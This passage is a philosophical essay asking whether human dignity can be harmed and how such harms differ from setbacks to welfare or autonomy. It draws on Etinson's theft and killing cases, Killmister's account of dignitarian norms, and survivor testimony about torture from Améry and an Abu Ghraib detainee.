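# Can dignity be harmed, and how do such harms differ from harms to welfare or autonomy?

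## What dignity, welfare and autonomy mean, and why harm to dignity is puzzling

On a view common in modern law and ethics, human dignity is an unearned worth or standing that all human beings share equally. The first sentence of the preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) refers to "inherent dignity", and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) derives its rights from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* lists four features that usually go with the idea in international law: every human person has dignity, nobody can lose it while remaining human, nobody has to do anything to keep it, and it takes priority when it conflicts with other considerations.

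International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, also forbids "outrages upon personal dignity", and survivors of torture or public humiliation often say that it damaged or destroyed their dignity. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can take a person's dignity away. If that idea is right, it is unclear what an attack on dignity damages.

One reply is that the attack damages something more familiar, for which "dignity" is a solemn name. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin gave this reply in a 2003 editorial, which Remy Debes discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dignity*. She called dignity a useless concept that "means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy". Other philosophers conclude that dignity is not inherent, so people can damage it. Others think that an attack can gravely wrong a person without diminishing their dignity. Much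 of the disagreement comes from people using "dignity" and "harm" for different things, so it is hard to choose between these replies without first defining both words.

The idea of "dignity" as something everyone has equally, without earning it, is fairly recent. Debes reports that neither the English word nor its Latin and French counterparts had a stable use in this sense until about 1830–1850. Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary gave the meaning "rank of elevation", and neither the American Declaration of Independence nor the US Constitution mentions human dignity. Philosophers tend to credit the newer sense to Immanuel Kant, who held that persons have a worth beyond any price, though Debes thinks they overrate his influence. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron instead traces it to people of lower rank gradually acquiring the rights of the nobility, until everyone held high rank. The older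 meanings are still in use.

### Four things people call dignity

Debes sorts uses of the word "dignity" into four groups. Dignity as bearing, which he calls gravitas, is composure and grace of manner. A best man loses some of it when he gets hiccups during his speech. Dignity as integrity means living up to standards of conduct, one's own or other people's. A food critic who has always paid for her own dinners damages hers when, short of money, she praises a restaurant in exchange for a free meal. Dignity as rank is elevated social position. A company attacks it when it moves a department head to a desk beside the photocopier, with the same title but no staff. The fourth group is human dignity, which a prison guard seems to attack when he makes a prisoner bark for his dinner.

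Only human dignity belongs to everyone equally. The other kinds come in degrees, and people often lose them. So when people say they lost their dignity in an ordeal, they may mean their composure or their standing in other people's eyes, and the dignity in the declarations was never at risk. This deflationary answer to the puzzle probably explains some of the talk, but it fits the prisoner poorly. He may have barked with perfect composure, he had no rank to lose, and the wrong in the guard's conduct does not seem to depend on either.

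The philosopher Suzy Killmister resists such a clean separation. On her account, dignity consists in being subject to certain standards and upholding them, and we violate someone's dignity when we prevent them from upholding those standards. The standards may be the person's own or their community's. A carer who leaves a fastidious man in dirty clothes would violate his dignity by his own standards, and very likely by his neighbours' too. The account explains why one word covers such different losses. But Killmister disagrees with the declarations in also holding that human dignity is a status people confer.

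### Inherent and constructed dignity

Debes separates two questions that older writers often treated as one. The first is what dignity is, meaning which properties something must have to count as dignity, such as being unearned, calling for respect or supporting rights. The second is what grounds dignity, meaning what it is about human beings that gives them dignity. People can fully agree on the first question and still disagree on the second. The most common answer to the second is the capacity for rational choice, but philosophers have also proposed sentience, membership in the human species, creation in the image of God and the capacity for caring relationships.

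Inherent dignity is dignity that a person has simply by being what they are, without anyone conferring it. It is tempting to read "inherent" as "indestructible", and that is a mistake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, everything turns on the ground. Someone who thinks humans have dignity because they have souls will probably think that nothing can destroy it. Someone who traces it to rational agency has to allow that extreme trauma or a sharp blow to the head might end it. (This would be an odd way for dignity to be fragile. A falling roof tile could do the job as well as a torturer, and nobody accuses roof tiles of degrading people.)

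Constructed dignity exists through social relations, norms or recognition, but theories of it have little else in common. Stephen Darwall ties dignity to second-personal standing, the authority to make claims on others and to be answered by them, while Waldron ties it to the high rank that modern law extends to everyone. Such views make damage to dignity easier to explain. If people create dignity by recognising one another, they can presumably damage it by refusing to. But a person whom everyone despises then seems to have the least dignity when they most need to appeal to it. A defender can answer that the recognition need not come from the people in the room. Under the norms of a wider community, a prisoner may still count as a human being even if a guard despises him. This answer helps much less when the whole society agrees with the guard.

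Killmister argues that dignity's fragility counts strongly against its being inherent. Testing that argument requires cases as extreme as torture and the camps. Waldron shows that at least one apparent contradiction is harmless. Human rights charters call dignity inherent but also require governments to establish it, as though it were missing. But a man may be legally free while someone holds him in chains. Calling him free then both states his status and demands that others act on it. Similarly, an attacker might strip a person of all recognition without changing their underlying rank.

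### Setbacks to welfare and to autonomy

A welfare harm makes someone's life go worse, as pain, injury, distress and poverty do. An autonomy harm interferes with someone's ability to decide and act for themselves. A kidnapper usually inflicts both, but either can occur without the other. A doctor who secretly gives a patient medicine he has refused may improve the patient's health while overriding his decision, whereas a wasp sting causes pain without overriding any decision.

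The idea of harm as a setback owes most to the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, he says that a person has an interest in something when they have a stake in it, meaning that they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. He conceded in a footnote that this definition is strictly circular, but kept it because he found the picture of a stake useful. What he called welfare interests are interests in things a person needs whatever their plans, such as health and enough money. Other interests are in long-range goals, such as writing a book or raising a family. Strong desire alone does not create an interest. A football fan with no bet on the match may badly want his team to win, but a defeat will disappoint him without harming him.

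Setbacks can also go unnoticed. *Harm* (Cohen, 2018) describes someone who blocks a pay rise that a colleague would have received but wasn't expecting. The colleague is worse off but feels nothing.

Feinberg also insisted that what is bad in a person need not be bad *for* them. He imagined a contented scoundrel who profits from his greed and vanity. Few people would trade places with him, yet on Feinberg's view his character harms him only if he has a stake in being good. This view seems to imply, awkwardly, that a man who has never cared about respect is not harmed when someone degrades him, provided he loses nothing else by it. Feinberg's followers could reply that respect is a welfare interest like health, something people need whether they want it or not. That is plausible, since people whom others hold in contempt can expect worse jobs and worse medical care. But then the harm lies in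 the jobs and the care, and the account still hasn't identified a harm to dignity itself.

An attack on dignity need not be an attack on choice, even though many philosophers ground dignity in the capacity for choice. Someone can violate a status without affecting what it is based on. For example, an official who denies a passport to a woman who is a citizen by birth fails to respect her citizenship, but doesn't change the fact that she was born in the country. Still, the basis of dignity is bound to shape the duties it creates to some extent. If people have dignity because they can choose, then protecting their choices will be a large part of respecting their dignity, and cases where dignity is at stake but choice is not will take some effort to find.

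### Harming someone and wronging them

In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg distinguished setting back a person's interests from another ordinary sense of "harm", which is wronging them or treating them unjustly. Cohen, who builds on the book, uses one of its examples to show why the law needs both. If a sneeze blows over someone very frail, the sneezer sets back his interests but does not wrong him, and nobody thinks the government should suppress sneezing. When interpreting the harm principle, John Stuart Mill's rule that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, Feinberg counted only setbacks that are also wrongs.

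A harm to dignity may be the reverse of the sneeze, a wrong that sets back no interest. Such wrongs are hard to identify because it is easy to invent an interest that they set back. Cohen holds that a visitor who walks into someone's home and starts an unwelcome speech sets back the owner's interest in controlling what happens there. That may be right, but a philosopher could use the same method to credit everyone with an interest in not being mocked, and another in having their dignity respected, until every wrong was a setback by definition. That would settle whether harm to dignity goes beyond harm to welfare before anyone examined a case. A fairer rule is to count something as a welfare harm only if one can explain, without mentioning the wrong itself, how the person's life goes worse.

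### Two kinds of respect

Philosophers usually describe wrongs against dignity as failures of respect, which brings in another ambiguous word. Clara Lingle, in *Rethinking Respect*, starts from a puzzle that Darwall posed in 1977. Moralists claim that all persons are entitled to respect, and yet everyone also thinks that some people deserve more of it than others. Darwall's solution was that these are different attitudes. Recognition respect means giving due weight to what someone is when deciding how to act towards them. Appraisal respect is esteem for their character or achievements. A judge sentencing a murderer may have no appraisal respect for him at all, and still owe him a fair hearing and a cell fit for a human being. (Some philosophers think that the worst criminals forfeit even this. Others deny that anyone can.)

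Human dignity calls for recognition respect, so a harsh book review or a frank refusal to admire someone does not attack it, however much it hurts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) lists interfering with people's efforts to make their own decisions and humiliating them as separate examples of failing to respect persons. This suggests, though it does not prove, that Macklin's equation of dignity with respect for autonomy leaves something out.

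Lingle objects that Darwall never explains why his two attitudes are both kinds of *respect*. She tries to derive respectful treatment of persons from something closer to esteem, an inclination to take up another person's perspective because one values it. Her account may better explain where respect comes from, but Darwall's distinction is enough to tell contempt apart from mere low opinion.

### Loss and violation

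"Harm to dignity" can mean a loss of dignity or a violation of it. A person who suffers a loss has less dignity than before. A violation occurs when someone treats a person in a way their dignity forbids, whether or not the person loses any of it. Similarly, an official who turns an eligible voter away from the polling station violates her right to vote, but she still has that right, which is why she can complain.

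On the most common reading of Kant, every attack on dignity violates it without diminishing it. Persons have a worth that they can neither lose nor forfeit, and using them merely as means is wrong because they still have that worth. People who believe dignity is inherent can therefore answer the opening puzzle by saying that the attack damages the person, or the relation between attacker and victim, and is an outrage because the person has dignity. People who believe dignity is constructed can also accept that it can be violated without being lost, and add that enough violations may lead to a loss.

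The answer implies that a survivor who says her dignity was destroyed is either mistaken or talking about something else, perhaps her self-respect. It may also make the category of dignity violations too broad. If dignity is the foundation of all human rights, every breach of a human right violates it, and calling something a violation of dignity no longer identifies a particular kind of wrong. This is one reason the philosopher Adam Etinson favours a negative method, which starts from violations of dignity and works back towards a definition.

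### Changing one detail

Most real attacks on dignity also hurt people and restrict them, so a list of atrocities cannot show whether dignity adds anything to welfare and autonomy. A better test is to hold both fixed, change one detail, and check whether dignity is still at stake.

Suppose a volunteer at a soup kitchen hands a man stew in a bowl. Now suppose she instead hands him the same stew in a dog's dish, clean and the same size, because she thinks it suits him. He is thick-skinned and shrugs it off. He eats equally well in both cases, and because there is another kitchen next door, he is equally free to walk away. Most people will still feel that the volunteer has done something to him in the second case that she did not do in the first.

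A sceptic will look for a difference in welfare or autonomy between the two cases. Other diners might see the dish and treat the man worse afterwards, so the story should include no other diners. He had no say about either the dish or the bowl, so the cases don't differ in that respect. If the feeling goes away once such differences are removed, Macklin was right about this case. If it stays, welfare and autonomy cannot explain all of it, though it might still be a reaction to plain rudeness. The comparison also doesn't show whether the man has lost any dignity or only suffered a violation of it.

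## Two thefts and two killings: which wrongs touch dignity

The method of changing one detail of a story also works for serious crimes. Etinson (2020), in *What's So Special About Human Dignity?*, begins with an everyday theft. Sheila cycles to work, locks her bicycle to a rack beside many others, and finds it gone that evening. The thief has wronged her, since other people have a duty not to take her bicycle without her consent. But Etinson thinks most people would resist calling the theft a violation of her human dignity.

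In his second version, Sheila is disabled. Her adapted bicycle was custom-built at great cost and is her only way of getting about independently. The thief planned the theft to take that independence away. It is now much more natural to say that he has attacked her dignity.

The killings follow the same pattern. Two armed men try to steal Charlie's backpack outside his apartment building. He struggles, and one of them panics and fatally shoots him in the chest. This is a terrible crime, but not obviously one against his dignity. In other versions, the men make Charlie kneel and shoot him from behind, or shoot him in the head in cold blood, or attack him because he is an immigrant who they think doesn't belong in their country. Charlie dies in every version, but these provoke a kind of outrage that the panicked shot does not.

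Teenagers who break a shop window for fun commit only vandalism. If they are young members of the Ku Klux Klan, and the shop belongs to an African American family who have just moved into a mostly white neighbourhood, they also attack the family's dignity.

Etinson concludes that violations of dignity are a distinct kind of wrong. They are not simply the gravest wrongs, since the theft of the adapted bicycle touches dignity more clearly than the panicked shooting does, even though the shooting is the graver wrong.

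### Starting from violations

Etinson's negative method uses judgements about cases to settle how people must treat one another to respect dignity. He asks what dignity is and what gives it to human beings only afterwards, and leaves most of these questions for another occasion. Lawyers had long done something similar without a theory. In 1983 the legal scholar Oscar Schachter, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that people generally assume they can recognise a violation of dignity even if they cannot define the word.

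Kaufmann, Kuch and colleagues (2011) had already set out this method, which they called a "negative approach", in *Humiliation, Degradation, Dehumanization*. They complained that philosophers argued about dignity mostly through abortion, euthanasia and genetic enhancement, while newspapers and UN documents used the word for torture, slavery and poverty. The contributors to their volume therefore start from practices that people call violations of dignity, and draw on law, testimony and historical documents. The editors offered this as material that any theory would have to explain or explain away, and did not expect it to produce a single theory. Etinson goes further and expects cases to rule out some theories.

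In the same volume, the philosopher Ralf Stoecker gives a reason for working this way. A young man in an outpatient nursing service published an account of his revenge on a senile client. The service used a bright washcloth for the face and upper body and a dark one for the legs and genitals. The young man washed the client's bottom with the dark cloth and then used it on the client's face. Nothing in the account suggests that the old man's health suffered, and he presumably never realised what had happened. He would certainly have refused if asked, but Stoecker thinks it forced to call the wrong merely a violation of his autonomy. Without the idea of dignity, Stoecker argues, philosophers would have trouble saying what was so vile about it.

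An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine also recommends starting with degradation, and studying it on its own merits instead of trying to deduce it from Kant. It cites J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher of ordinary language, who thought it a mistake to assume that the negative word always means the absence of the positive one. "Sober", for example, mostly means not drunk. "Dignity" may similarly be harder to define than "degradation".

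### Moral status, autonomy and inviolable rights

Etinson uses his cases against three families of theory. Those he calls "Gateway theories" equate dignity with moral status, meaning membership of the moral community. Some describe this status as intrinsic worth, and others, following Feinberg and Darwall, as the authority to claim what one is due. On either view, anyone who treats a person worse than morality requires violates that person's dignity. The theft of Sheila's ordinary bicycle is immoral and violates one of her rights, so these theories imply that it violates her dignity, but it doesn't seem to.

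A defender might say that the thief does violate her dignity, but too slightly for anyone to notice. Etinson answers that a minor wrong can still be obvious. Stealing a bicycle is not especially grave, but it is plainly wrong and plainly a breach of her rights. If that were enough to violate her dignity, the violation would be just as plain.

Theories that tie dignity to autonomy better explain the bicycle thefts. The philosopher James Griffin holds that dignity calls for respect for people's capacity to form a plan of life and act on it. Martha Nussbaum holds that it calls for conditions in which people can develop and use central human capabilities, such as practical reasoning and friendship. Either view could explain why it matters that the second thief takes away Sheila's independence. But a frightened shot to Charlie's chest and a cold-blooded shot to his head are equally against his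 wishes, and both end all his choices. These theories therefore make it hard to see why his posture or the gunman's opinion of him should make any difference.

The remaining theories equate dignity with inviolability. They hold that people have certain basic rights that nobody may override for the greater good of society, except perhaps in the most extraordinary circumstances. Etinson objects that every version of his stories involves a violation of the right to life, liberty or property, so on this view every version should be a blatant attack on dignity. The objection is less convincing for the thefts, because governments tax and requisition property all the time, and a defender can therefore deny that anyone's right to a bicycle is inviolable. But the right to life is a much better candidate for inviolability, and both the panicked gunman and the executioner violate it.

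### Three ways to degrade someone

Etinson argues that the more troubling versions all degrade the victim, in the dictionary sense of moving someone from a higher rank to a lower one. On his view, dignity is about social standing, and it requires people to avoid humiliating or degrading others and to help protect them from such treatment. In 1970 the sociologist Peter Berger argued that the old idea of honour, which depended on social roles and other people's approval, had been replaced by dignity, which individuals have apart from society. Etinson thinks Berger exaggerated the contrast, since an insult to honour and an attack on dignity both lower someone's standing.

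The simplest way to degrade someone is to hold a disrespectful attitude towards them. Social positions depend partly on what other people think. Two people aren't friends, for instance, unless each regards the other as a friend. Etinson infers that a white supremacist degrades his black neighbour even if he always treats him as an equal, because he does not regard him as one. This is the least secure part of the account, because one man's secret opinion hardly changes the neighbour's standing in the town. It may be more accurate to say that the supremacist has a vice than that he has done something to his neighbour.

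People can also degrade others by acting in ways that express disrespect. Here Etinson relies on Anderson and Pildes, who set out in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000) to explain how actions, including those of governments, can have meanings. They define an attitude towards a person as a set of dispositions to notice things about them, react emotionally, deliberate and act. Loving parents, for example, notice when a toddler pokes a key into an electrical socket, feel alarm, and treat the danger as an urgent reason to act. To express an attitude in action is to act on the reasons it provides.

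An action can express an attitude without communicating it. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, but she doesn't want anyone to read them. The person acting also doesn't have to feel the attitude. Anderson and Pildes imagine legislators who deny black people the vote just to please white constituents. The law expresses contempt even if no legislator feels any.

They use hospital visits to show how the reason for an act can make it wrong. One man doesn't visit his mother in hospital because he might infect her. Another doesn't visit his mother because he wants to avoid some unpleasantness. The second man is at fault for treating that aim as a reason for this act, which expresses a callous attitude towards his mother. The act alone isn't the problem, since the first man does the same thing, and neither is the aim alone, since avoiding unpleasantness is a good reason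 not to watch television. The rules in such a theory therefore take the form "take (or do not take) goal G as a reason for doing A". They don't require people to express as much respect as possible, just as grammar doesn't require people to utter as many correct sentences as they can. Consequences still matter, because ignoring what one's actions do to people is one way of failing to care about them.

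An act can express disrespect even when the person means well, because public standards help to settle what it expresses. A visitor from another culture may express disrespect by not shaking hands, and teenagers who sound a car horn at night to call a friend express a lack of consideration for the neighbours. In Etinson's view, making Charlie kneel for execution would be a grave symbolic degradation even if his killers held him in high regard. A person's reasons also affect what an act expresses. A driver who cuts in during rush hour is a nuisance, but one who does it because the other driver comes from a poor neighbourhood expresses contempt for people like her.

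An expressive harm lies in the attitude an act expresses rather than in the act's other effects. Calling this a harm may seem odd, and Anderson and Pildes do not explicitly connect it with dignity. Etinson makes that connection through social relationships. Someone who doesn't know that a colleague despises her can at least deal with him under a pretence of equality. Once he insults her to her face, the pretence ends, and they have to carry on with both knowing how little he thinks of her.

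Finally, people can degrade someone by removing the marks of social standing. Every society has norms about what makes a person respectable, such as their clothes, work, money and ability to look after themselves. People who fall short of these norms are likely to attract contempt, and may come to feel it for themselves. A persecutor can cause this, and so can bad luck or a wealthy government that leaves some of its citizens in squalor. The theft of the adapted bicycle degrades Sheila partly because it makes her depend on other people, which her society treats as shameful. Etinson thinks people should challenge any norm that stigmatises a condition nobody chose, but while the stigma exists, a thief can expose Sheila to it.

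This would cover far too much if every humiliation counted, including an athlete's crushing defeat or a scholar's seeing a rival refute her life's work. Etinson replies that these people lose standing *as* an athlete or *as* a scholar. Human dignity concerns a person's basic standing as an equal member of society, whatever other positions they hold. In a related example from The Philosophers' Magazine, someone who misses an easy question in a general knowledge quiz may feel humiliated, but nobody has degraded him. If he takes it well, he may even keep his dignity in the sense of composure.

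### A cleaner pair

Etinson's pairs are persuasive, but the two versions in each pair differ in too many ways. The Sheila who loses an adapted bicycle loses more money and more freedom than the other Sheila, and she has reason to be frightened because somebody has singled her out. The man kneeling with a gun behind him has time to realise that he is about to die, and he spends his last moments obeying orders. A welfare theorist can point to his terror, and an autonomy theorist can point to the orders. Malice also adds to suffering: according to the magazine essay, if someone crushes your hand, it hurts more to learn that he meant to do it. So a sceptic like Macklin could accept all of Etinson's judgements and explain them as responses to harms to welfare and autonomy.

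Blame is another possible explanation for them, but it is easier to dismiss. Planned crimes are usually more blameworthy than panicked ones, and perhaps people use the word "dignity" when a criminal makes them especially angry. But a nephew who quietly poisons his uncle for the inheritance has planned a murder, and most people would condemn him at least as harshly as the gunman who panicked. Few would describe the poisoning as an attack on the uncle's dignity.

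A better comparison would keep the losses equal. Imagine that two thieves each steal a woman's bicycle from the same rack. Both want money, both have watched the owner lock up, and either would have taken either bicycle. Each leaves a note. One note reads "This lock was a waste of money", and the other reads "A bicycle is wasted on an animal like you". The police catch both thieves that evening but don't recover the bicycles, so neither woman has anything more to fear. Both women take the bus for a week until the insurer pays for a replacement. The second note is more upsetting, but the woman who received the first was fonder of her bicycle, so the two are equally miserable overall.

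The women have lost the same amount of welfare and control over their lives, but only the thief who calls his victim an animal seems to have attacked her dignity. The other thief also mocks his victim, but only as a buyer of locks. This supports Etinson's claim that contempt for someone as a human being is a distinct kind of wrong, not just more distress or restriction.

A welfare theorist can still reply that one woman misses her bicycle while the other feels humiliated, and that "harm to dignity" may just be a name for the pain of humiliation. Cases of degradation in which nobody feels humiliated would answer this objection, if there are any.

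The notes also test only contempt and its expression. The loss of marks of standing is much harder to isolate, because most of these marks, such as work, money and mobility, are also good for people and give them control over their lives. Etinson mentions Justin Levene, a paraplegic man who dragged himself through Luton Airport after baggage handlers lost his motorised wheelchair. He did so to show that the loss was a matter of "personal dignity". Presumably the handlers had nothing against him, so contempt doesn't explain his complaint, but the loss of his mobility might explain it completely.

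One could look for a mark of standing that does its owner no other good. Suppose a prison runs out of tracksuits and, with no ill will, gives one man a toddler's romper suit in his size, as warm and comfortable as the other prisoners' clothes. He looks ridiculous and has a complaint that the others lack, but it is less clear that anyone has violated his human dignity. If the staff find tracksuits the next morning and can't be bothered to give him one, the case that they have violated it becomes much stronger. This suggests that losing a mark of standing matters to dignity largely because of the attitudes behind the loss.

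### Whether the word is evidence

All these judgements are about when to use a word, and Etinson cites no survey of what people would say about Sheila or Charlie. Even if most people agreed with him, they might do so only because the word has historically been associated with rank. Given that history, it is not very surprising that a method based on usage finds dignity to be about rank. Killmister also treats fit with everyday speech as evidence for a theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open how far theorists should defer to everyday speech.

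Etinson cites legal usage in support of his theory, but only some of it supports him. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 ban outrages upon personal dignity and single out "humiliating and degrading treatment". The International Criminal Court's definition of the same crime covers a perpetrator who "humiliated, degraded or otherwise violated the dignity" of someone. Etinson says that this equates violating dignity with degradation, but the word "otherwise" implies that a person can violate someone's dignity without humiliating or degrading them. The preambles to the human rights covenants also derive rights in general from dignity, which suits the moral-status theories better than his own. He suggests that such preambles invite people to see one another as equals rather than supply a premise from which every right follows. That reading is reasonable, but it relies on his theory to interpret usage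 that was meant to support the theory.

Marcus Düwell, a critic of the method, argues in a chapter of the volume by Kaufmann and colleagues that nobody can pick out violations of dignity without already having some idea of what dignity is. For example, traditional religious thinkers believed that people compromise their own dignity by behaving in religiously unacceptable ways, and anyone who leaves such behaviour off a list of violations has already made a theoretical choice. Düwell also expects the method to favour visible wrongs between individuals over unjust institutions or wrongs to future generations. Etinson's main cases fit this expectation, since they all involve a thief, a vandal or a gunman.

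The judgements still have some value despite these objections. When people consistently describe two cases differently, that is good evidence that the cases differ in some way that matters to them, but much weaker evidence about what the difference is.

### The best reply for moral status

A moral-status theorist can use this gap. Every burglar breaks laws that the courts enforce, but only people who defy the court itself are charged with contempt. Similarly, the man who takes Sheila's ordinary bicycle breaks a rule that protects her because she has moral status, but he doesn't deny that she has it, and he may even think he owes her an apology. The men who make Charlie kneel act as if he had no claim on them at all. If people reserve "violation of dignity" for acts that deny the status itself, they will judge the thefts and killings as Etinson expects, and dignity can still be moral status.

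Etinson's main target was the claim that every wrong to a person violates their dignity, and the reply gives up that claim. Etinson also concedes in a footnote that moral-status theories capture a real demand of dignity if they apply to attitudes, because people must *see* one another as having moral worth and authority. He later says that a person can breach someone's rights without violating their dignity, but cannot fail to see them as an equal holder of rights without violating it. This is very close to the comparison with contempt of court.

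The two sides still disagree about whether the standing at stake is moral or social, and one of Etinson's examples is a problem for the social answer. In a misogynistic society, men may find it humiliating to cook and clean. Etinson says that asking them to do it doesn't attack their human dignity, because it doesn't threaten their equality, whereas the norms that confine women to such work do threaten women's equality. He is surely right, but women in that society are not the social equals of men, so the equality he appeals to must be a rank they *ought* to have rather than one their society already gives them. Moral status would explain why they ought to have it. Etinson could agree, since he set out to describe what dignity requires and left open what gives people dignity.

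Even then, the two views would disagree about a theft that Etinson does not discuss. Suppose a thief takes Sheila's adapted bicycle only to sell it, without knowing that she is disabled. He leaves her as dependent on other people and as exposed to stigma as the malicious thief did. Etinson's account implies that this impact alone degrades her to some extent. A moral-status theorist would say that the thief has seriously harmed her welfare and her autonomy, and that description seems complete.

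## Torture and the camps: whether dignity can be destroyed

In July 1943 the Gestapo arrested Jean Améry, an Austrian writer who had fled to Belgium and joined a small resistance group. He was carrying anti-Nazi fliers meant for German soldiers. His captors tortured him, classed him as a Jew and deported him to Auschwitz. He survived several camps, and British troops freed him from Bergen-Belsen in April 1945. In *The Experience of Torture*, from his book *At the Mind's Limits*, Améry (1966) tried to say what the torture had taken from him, but he was reluctant to call it dignity.

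Améry wrote that people who have never been beaten like to say a prisoner loses his human dignity with the first blow. He admitted he didn't know exactly what human dignity was. One man, he observed, thinks he has lost it when he can't take a daily bath, and another when he has to speak to an official in a foreign language. But Améry was certain that the first blow destroyed something, which he provisionally called "trust in the world". He mainly meant the certainty that other people will respect the boundaries of one's body, which he thought were also the boundaries of one's self.

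Améry thought the damage came less from the pain than from the victim's helplessness. Someone who can hit back can repair the breach, while someone who can't will normally expect help. He thought this expectation was as basic to human beings as the struggle to survive. A child in pain expects a hot-water bottle and a wounded soldier expects an ambulance, but a prisoner whom a policeman has just punched knows that nobody is coming. Améry wrote that a part of life then ends and nothing can revive it.

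Diner points out in *Memory displaced* that Améry wrote his essay on torture twenty-two years after the event, so this was not a first reaction. In a later passage, which the bookseller Powell's quotes, Améry says that trust in the world collapses partly at the first blow and completely under torture, and that "the shame of destruction cannot be erased."

Améry was more hopeful about dignity. Achtenberg (2016), in *Force Inside Identity*, discusses another essay from Améry's book, in which he writes about being a Jew and about "punching a human face". She takes him to agree with Jean-Paul Sartre and Frantz Fanon that the possibility of physical resistance restores an element of dignity. *Améry and Sartre* describes the outcome as a "dignified Jewishness", which means preserving the memory of the Holocaust while revolting against oppression.

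So trust, for Améry, is gone for good, but a person can win back some dignity, and he doesn't need his attacker's permission to do it. Neither of the simple theories explains this very well. If nobody can lose dignity, there is nothing to win back. If other people confer it, hitting one of them seems an odd way to get it. (Perhaps the punch forces the other man to deal with someone he had been treating as a thing.)

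### Torture as humiliation

The philosopher David Luban connects torture with dignity more directly. He calls nonhumiliation "the paradigm of what respecting human dignity means", though it may not be all there is to dignity (quoted in Coghlan, *The Moral Depth of Human Dignity*). He thinks torture is "uniquely evil" because it subordinates the victim so completely. People under torture may lose control of their bodies and minds and beg the torturer for mercy. Améry, writing as a victim, recalls a kind of admiration for men who could reduce a person to "a body and a whimpering prey of death" (quoted in Anderson 2016, *Absurd Dignity*).

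Coghlan supports Luban with a story from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. In Lodz, Nazis forced a rabbi to spit on a Torah scroll. In fear of his life, he obeyed until his mouth was dry. One of the Nazis then spat into his mouth, and the rabbi went on spitting.

A beating would have hurt the rabbi more and would have been enough to destroy his trust in the world. But the Nazis wanted him to desecrate what he held sacred with his own mouth, and a beating could not have achieved that. The trust Améry describes and the nonhumiliation Luban describes therefore seem to be different things, although torturers usually attack both.

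Still, neither the story nor Luban's remark settles whether the rabbi had less dignity afterwards. Someone who believes that dignity is inherent can agree that the Nazis committed a terrible violation of the rabbi's dignity but hold that he lost none of it. Showing that people can lose dignity requires a further argument, and Killmister provides the most developed one.

### Taking survivors at their word

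In 2004, a man named al-Rawi, whose captors had tortured him at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, said, "I feel I lost my dignity". He couldn't raise his head in his own home, and he broke off his engagement because he felt he couldn't get his dignity back. Killmister quotes him as a representative case in her 2017 paper *Dignity: Personal, Social, Human*, and thinks any theory of dignity has to explain such statements or explain them away.

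This is one of three demands she makes of a theory of dignity. The theory should explain how acts such as torture reduce a person's dignity and what harm this does, which she calls the vulnerability desideratum. It should explain why every human being commands respect, and what kind. Least importantly, it should explain why some people have more dignity than others, as Nelson Mandela seemed to when he kept his grace and compassion under pressure.

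She avoids the word "violation" because it can mean either breaking a rule or damaging a thing. She uses "damage" for a loss of dignity and "affront" for a violation that leaves dignity intact. She objects that, on the broadly Kantian view, torture can only be an affront, because everyone has the same dignity and can't lose it.

Killmister thinks that leaves something out. Al-Rawi suffered physically and emotionally, and his captors denied him the respect they owed him, but something about him also changed, and he found it helpful to call that change a loss of dignity. Until someone finds another name for the change, she sees some reason to use the one that victims use.

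Améry, also a victim, suggested another name for the harm: the loss of "trust in the world". But that doesn't quite fit what al-Rawi describes. A man who has only lost his trust in others might lock his door and avoid policemen, but he would have less reason to hang his head at home or think that he could no longer marry. Those reactions sound more like shame, which Améry also mentions and which is the starting point of Killmister's theory.

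### Standards that people are ashamed to break

Killmister begins with a Google image search. "Dignity" brought up military funerals, royalty and the care of old people, while "indignity" brought up drunks urinating in public. She doesn't claim that these results settle what the word means, but they suggested to her that having dignity involves being subject to standards and being dignified involves upholding them.

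The only standards that count are those that the person, or their community, thinks it shameful to break. Traffic rules usually don't qualify, because most people who run a red light don't feel undignified, even if they believe in obeying traffic signals. In her 2020 book, Killmister calls the standards that count dignitarian norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her later, slightly wider definition, on which people regard upholding such a norm as "ennobling" or breaking it as disgraceful or debasing.

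Personal dignity depends on the norms a person accepts for themselves. The Queen of England presumably thought it shameful to burp in public, so doing so would have made her less dignified by her own standards. Other people can damage personal dignity by forcing someone to break such a norm. If a woman thinks she must keep her head covered in public, a man who pulls off her scarf makes her less dignified. This also explains humiliation. To humiliate someone, a tormentor has to find out what they would be ashamed to do or be, and then make them do or be it, as the Nazis in Lodz evidently understood.

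What the rabbi did could be shameful even though he acted in fear of his life, because many dignitarian norms are about what happens to a person rather than fault. Someone who would hate to appear naked in public would hate it no less if a guard had taken their clothes.

Social dignity depends on the norms of a community. Killmister imagines Nora, a woman with a cognitive disability so severe that she accepts no norms and never feels shame. A group of young men persuade her to undress, photograph her in compromising poses and share the pictures online. On Killmister's account, Nora has no personal dignity to damage, but the men damage her social dignity by making her break the community's norms of sexual conduct. Killmister points out that their cruelty only makes sense because Nora, unlike a rock, is subject to those norms.

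Damage to social dignity doesn't require cruelty. On Killmister's account, a flood that leaves a woman too destitute to live by her neighbours' standards damages her social dignity just as an oppressive government might.

Status dignity, by contrast, comes from belonging to a social category whose members command respectful treatment, whether or not anyone admires them. People stand when a judge enters a courtroom, and they owe this to a sloppy judge as much as to an impeccable one. *Is human dignity the ground of human rights* mentions a young Muslim lawyer in the Netherlands who refused to stand because he believed that all human beings have equal dignity. The paper replies that they do have equal dignity as human beings, but that some may also have a special dignity as judges.

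Killmister treats human dignity as an especially important example of status dignity. She thinks people have built a worldwide human community and given membership a meaning, which includes that every member is entitled to respect. She doesn't think that belonging to the human species commands respect in itself. Those who can't follow the community's norms, such as Nora, can still be honorary members.

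### Whether anyone can lose status dignity altogether

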